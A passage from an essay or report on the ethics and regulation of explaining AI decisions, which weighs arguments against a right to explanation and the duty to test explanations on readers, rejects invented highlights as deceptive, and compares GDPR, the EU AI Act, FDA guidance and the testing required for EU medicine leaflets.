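Other philosophers reject a right to explanation in most cases. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, would judge automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from the systems. Even if they are correct, designers who choose to offer explanations still have to take care over them and should not make them up.

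### Whether the demand for explanations is misdirected

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on the kind of system that makes it. Someone refused a loan should be given reasons whether a person or a program made the decision, while many uses of AI are too trivial to need any. The "catch" is that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, and people who know that could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

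The point about decisions is sound, and it suggests the duty to test should also depend on the stakes. The catch is less convincing, because people can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A doctor who could not write rules for diagnosing pneumonia still knows that low bone density is not a sign of it. Robbins partly answers this objection in the later paper by pointing out that a program may use a substitute for race that nobody recognises as one. An explanation can therefore expose some bad reasons without proving that there are no others.

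In that later paper, Robbins also argues that explanations have no ethical value when someone can check the output. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right. But doctors generally biopsy only moles that look suspicious. If the program classifies a cancer as harmless and the doctor agrees, the cancer may spread before anyone checks. *On the ethical and epistemological utility of explicable AI* (2022) defends explanations in medicine for other reasons, including their value for contact between doctors and patients. *Accuracy is not all you need!* bases its defense on what decision-makers need.

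If Robbins is right, an untested explanation has no ethical benefit to weigh against its risks, so the designer should leave it out.

### Whether readers differ too much

Six judges in Voorhees's study could not agree on which explanations were comprehensible, and people with and without a background in AI misread the same robot for different reasons. No test can establish what an explanation means to everyone, but designers only need to find the misreadings that are common or dangerous enough to matter.

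Small tests usually catch common mistakes but often miss rare ones. If 20% of surveyors misread the highlights in the same way, the chance that at least one of nine interviewees will do so is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. If only 5% make the mistake, the chance is 37%, and the team would need 59 interviews to raise it to 95%. A team should therefore interview more people when even a rare mistake could be disastrous. These figures assume that the interviewees are typical of surveyors, so they wouldn't apply if the team interviewed nine of its friends.

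Variation is a greater problem for language models because they write a new explanation for each user. Designers can test only a sample of these explanations, so they should promise at most that readers usually understand explanations of a certain kind.

### Sharing the duty

Insurers and surveyors, as well as designers, can prevent misreadings. An insurer decides how long surveyors spend on each roof, how much training they get and whether they learn that they missed something, and surveyors can read the instructions. Lima and colleagues accept that designers should not be liable when users misuse a system in ways nobody could foresee. They want the parties to settle their responsibilities when someone commissions the system, and they object to leaving users with duties that belonged to an earlier stage.

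Testing the explanation is mostly the designer's job for practical reasons. The designer can test it before anyone relies on the product, can change the display if the test goes badly, and needs to do this only once for all customers. Otherwise, a hundred insurers would have to repeat the same interviews, and each might assume that another had done them. But the insurer should check whether the results apply to its own staff. If the designer disclosed that it tested the highlights on experienced surveyors, and the insurer gives them to trainees, the responsibility moves to the insurer.

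### A faithful explanation that looks senseless

Suppose a new version of the roof program predicts hidden water damage beneath the tiles and is correct for 90% of roofs. Its highlights faithfully show that it relies on the gutters. Overflowing gutters do predict hidden damage in the area, but surveyors think the highlights are absurd and reject good advice. The team could show the highlights as they are, simplify them and add a sentence about why gutters matter, replace them with invented highlights on the tiles, or show only the result. The figures in this table are invented. The last column assumes that surveyors follow the advice just as often in another region, where gutters are a poor guide and the program is right only half the time.

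| What surveyors see | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions, program 90% right | Correct decisions, program 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 80% | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| Faithful highlights on the gutters | 60% | 30% | 61% | 65% |
| Simplified highlights with a sentence about gutters | 80% | 50% | 77% | 65% |
| Invented highlights on the tiles | 95% | 90% | 86.5% | 52.5% |

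Before choosing, the team has to check whether the gutters are a sound reason. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, which may have learned from noise in its training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) stresses that a model's true mechanism need not match what people believe. A surveyor cannot tell these cases apart, but the team can, for example by testing the program on damaged roofs with clean gutters. If it fails on those roofs, the surveyors were right to be suspicious and the team should fix the program.

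If the reason is sound, the invented highlights produce the most correct decisions in the original area. One defense of them is that surveyors want to do their job, not study the program. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users preferred explanations they could understand and use to technically faithful ones, and never asked how the algorithm worked. It recommends explanations that are plausible in context. But one expert it quotes distinguished false statements from correct information that had played no part in the original result, and another feared that false explanations could be especially dangerous in medicine. The first expert's distinction suggests an honest alternative. If there is a damp stain on the ceiling below, the program can point it out as separate evidence for the surveyor to inspect, without presenting it as the reason for the prediction.

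Invented reasons are much harder to defend. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, this is because readers want to understand how the system decided, not to be persuaded that it decided correctly. Jin and colleagues compare rewarding explanations for plausibility to rewarding auditors for favourable reports. A team that wants surveyors to accept nearly everything could openly let the program decide, and the table shows that 90% of decisions would then be correct. Invented highlights produce fewer correct decisions and leave a surveyor to take the blame. They also produce the fewest correct decisions of the four in the region where gutters are a poor guide.

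Showing only the result deceives nobody, and in the original area it works better than showing the unexplained highlights. Withholding the truth from competent adults because they might react badly is paternalistic if it is done for their own good. Here the team would be doing it mainly to protect the homeowner, who bears most of the harm from the surveyor's mistakes. The charge of paternalism is much stronger when the homeowner asks why the insurer refused a claim, because the homeowner's own interests are at stake and they may want to challenge the decision. The team can meet both concerns by leaving the highlights off the main screen and supplying them on request. None of this justifies a company hiding the highlights because they reveal a real flaw.

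The simplified highlights with a sentence about gutters look like the best option in the table only on the assumption that the sentence works. Surveyors might ignore it or find it so reassuring that they stop checking, so the team has to test it. The team also has to avoid simplifying too much. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* cites the view that an approximate explanation can give particular users enough understanding for a particular task. Surveyors need to understand when to doubt the program, so a version that no longer mentions gutters leaves out too much. If the sentence fails the test, the team should show the result with the program's record of accuracy and keep the faithful highlights available.

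### How much testing a designer owes

The duty to test explanations is strongest when a mistake could do serious harm, when readers lack the ability or time to check the answer, and when the designer controls what they see. A volunteer who publishes a free highlighting tool has a weaker duty because they cannot interview the users of every product that will include it.

| Situation | What the designer owes |
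|---|---|
| Low stakes, and readers can easily judge the answer, as with a film recommendation | A truthful explanation, and a correction if users report that it misleads them |
| Moderate stakes, or readers can check with some effort, as with the price of a used car | Interviews with a few typical readers before release |
| High stakes, and readers cannot readily check, as with a diagnosis or hidden roof damage | Interviews, a comparison of decisions with and without the explanation, and further checks after release |
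| Little control over the final display, as with a free software library | A clear statement of the method's limits and of whether anyone has tested it on readers; whoever builds it into a product takes on the duty to test |

Vredenburgh similarly makes the right to an explanation depend on what is at stake. The right does not apply when little is at stake. An institution that imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to may not use a procedure so opaque that they cannot learn how to meet its rules. When it distributes benefits people compete for, more abstract explanations may be enough, as long as the competitors are equally well placed to use them.

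Some designers will not be able to afford the tests their product needs. The roof team could then leave out the highlights, or release them only to a few surveyors whose work someone else checks. A welfare office that stops someone's payments cannot withhold its explanation if the person has a right to know why. It must pay for a test of the explanation, a caseworker who can explain the decision in person, or both.

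## What laws and standards require of explanations

If a welfare office in the European Union stops someone's payments by a fully automated decision, the law entitles that person to an explanation. Whether the office must also check that people understand its explanations is a separate question. Rules can require that an explanation exist, be accurate, be understandable to its readers, or be tested on them, but few require testing.

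The US standards institute, NIST, separates the first three. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended readers understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
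- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. A program that identifies birds should say so when someone gives it a picture of an apple.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so even a placebic explanation might satisfy it. An explanation is "meaningful" here if it is understood, even if it does not match human reasoning. A surveyor could understand that a program relies on gutters and still find that absurd.

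The second principle depends on what readers understand, so a designer needs evidence from readers to know whether a system meets it. Phillips and colleagues describe several ways to get that evidence, including forward simulation, but they set no pass mark, and following their report is voluntary. They warn that people may ignore an explanation they do not understand. The experiments suggest that people may instead misunderstand it and act on it, which would be worse.

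A law that requires software to give accurate and intelligible reasons sets a standard that people don't reliably meet. Phillips and colleagues cite studies in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made, and others in which forensic scientists' explanations misled or confused jurors. But designers can test a program's explanations on many readers before it is used to make decisions, which they can't do with a judge.

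### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Only the preamble mentions an explanation of the decision itself, so it was unclear whether anyone had a right to one.

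The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK sought an explanation, the company said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The explanation was fairly simple, but it seemed to describe a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

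The Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and let them understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. A company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, it has to explain how it reached the real one.

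The judgment therefore requires an explanation to be both accurate and understandable, but it gives the reader little way to check the accuracy. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year. CK could have used these to check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal, and a formula alone would be too hard to understand. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This provides an independent look at the system, but only in disputes that reach a court or regulator.

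The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The curves in the credit card study by Xuan and colleagues showed roughly this, and people drew unsupported conclusions from them even when they read them correctly. A judge might well find the same curves intelligible, and the judgment does not require anyone to ask applicants what they concluded.

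The ruling offers some protection against cherry-picked explanations. The woman whose bank mentioned only her income could not tell that it had also used her sex, so that explanation does not appear to meet the ruling's standard. She would still need some reason to suspect the omission before she could complain.

### The AI Act and its changing dates

The GDPR right applies only to decisions in which no person plays a real part. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers systems that advise people, if it classes them as high-risk. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and welfare. The Act places different duties on providers, who develop a system, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

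Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be correct and comprehensible. They need to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a system could comply without explaining individual outputs.

Under Article 14, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly, to override it, and to remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance. Many of the experiments found over-reliance, but the article requires only that overseers be aware of it, not that providers reduce it. In the experiment with skin lesions, a warning that predictions could be fragile had no consistent effect on calibration.

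Neither article mentions testing with readers. Article 9 requires providers to test whether a system complies with this part of the Act. A regulator could take that to include testing whether deployers interpret the output correctly, but a provider could equally argue that clear instructions are enough.

Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The article does not expressly require explanations to be accurate, although a false explanation could hardly be meaningful.

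In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Provision | Original date | Current date | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |
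| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Formally yes |

The amendment does not mention Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that obligations it does not address keep their dates. But probably few people can use the right, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. When those rules take effect, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installed a credit-scoring program in 2026 could therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind it now and may never do so. A welfare office has a weaker argument, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

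A deployer that accepts the duty to explain a decision may still struggle to fulfil it. The instructions that would help come from the provider, but Article 13 does not require the provider to supply them until 16 months after Article 86 took effect. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff who read explanations. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

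### When an explanation exempts medical software

In the United States, some medical software can be exempt from regulation as a device partly because it explains its recommendations. A 2016 law sets four criteria for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

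The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria. For the fourth, it recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the software, what data it relied on, and what is known, unknown or missing for the particular patient. It also recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time for a review and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. But according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has not made clear which decisions count as urgent.

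Much of what the agency recommends is evidence a clinician can check. In one of its examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines it followed and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. A doctor can compare these with the patient's record, which is much easier than working out what a heat map means. Image-reading programs, like those in most of the clinical studies described earlier, do not qualify for the exemption, however good their explanations are.

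The exemption gives developers a strong reason to supply explanations. In *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the law firm Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest above all in labelling and interfaces that support independent judgement. The exemption gives developers less reason to find out whether clinicians use the explanations, because it depends on what the software is intended to do, and a test in which doctors accepted wrong recommendations without reading the explanations would weaken the developer's case.

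The criterion also assumes that clinicians will depend less on a recommendation if they can review its basis. In the small study by Bussone and colleagues, clinicians with fuller explanations accepted more of the system's diagnoses, both correct and incorrect. If that happened with an exempt product, the feature that freed it from regulation would also increase the risk of over-reliance.

The FDA comes close to addressing this when it says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to evaluate whether their software meets the fourth criterion. It does not say which cases, or what result would be good enough. The 2026 guidance is also more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.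 This could affect reliance, because in both of the small medical-imaging studies where explanations made clinicians safer, clinicians were prompted to compare alternatives, and a single recommendation removes that prompt.

### Medicine leaflets, which companies must test

EU law requires companies to test the leaflet in a box of medicine with readers. The leaflet must "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups" so that it is legible, clear and easy to use, and the company must give those results to the authority that approves the medicine. The European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006) applies this requirement to every medicine authorised after 30 October 2005.

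The usual method is a user test. The company first decides which information matters most, such as what the medicine is for, how to take it and its significant side effects. It then gives the leaflet to people likely to rely on it, who may be parents or other carers instead of patients. The results must show that these readers can find each piece of information, interpret it and describe what they would do. The company revises whatever caused trouble and submits the questionnaire, both versions of the leaflet and a summary of the problems. It can use another method if it can justify the choice.

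User testing can find problems that a readability review misses. The European Medicines Agency publishes public summaries of its decisions, which patient organisations review for readability. But *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* reports that people struggled to find and understand the key messages in one of these summaries. User testing identified the problems, and a revised version performed well.

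| Rule | Explanation must exist | Must be accurate | Must be understandable | Must be tested on readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's principles (voluntary) | Yes, if the system is meant to be explainable | Yes | Yes | No |
| GDPR | Yes, on request, for fully automated decisions with serious effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (not yet applicable) | Instructions, but not necessarily reasons for each output | Yes, for the instructions | Yes, for deployers | Not expressly |
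| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | Not expressly | Yes | No |
| FDA guidance (not binding) | Only to qualify for the exemption | Largely implied | Yes | In some cases, unspecified |
| EU medicine leaflets | Yes | Yes, the authority approves the text | Yes | Yes, or another justified form of consultation |

The leaflet rule shows that a duty to test can work, as companies have met it for two decades. They can refer to tests of similar leaflets instead of running a new test each time, for example when medicines belong to the same class or have the same safety issues. The Heads of Medicines Agencies' *Consultation with target patient groups* calls this "bridging". A leaflet that changes significantly generally needs a new test. Software companies could also share results for displays that work in the same way, provided the readers and decisions were similar. But models change more often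 than medicines, so regulators would have to decide which updates require a new test.

A leaflet is also easier to test than a program's explanations, because its text is the same for every patient while the explanations vary from case to case. Medicines need approval before they go on sale, so the authority can demand test results first. Much software doesn't need such approval, and the FDA's exemption removes the requirement for some products that would otherwise need it.

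The most important difference is that a reader who understands an explanation perfectly could still be misled, because the explanation may misrepresent the program or accompany a wrong answer. Regulators examine a leaflet's content separately, so anyone who understands the leaflet and follows it is probably doing the right thing. A leaflet-style test would have caught the surveyors who thought the highlights marked all the damage, but not those who read the highlights correctly and still accepted a wrong result. A similar rule for explanations would also have to require evidence that they are faithful, and a test with enough wrong outputs to show whether readers reject them.
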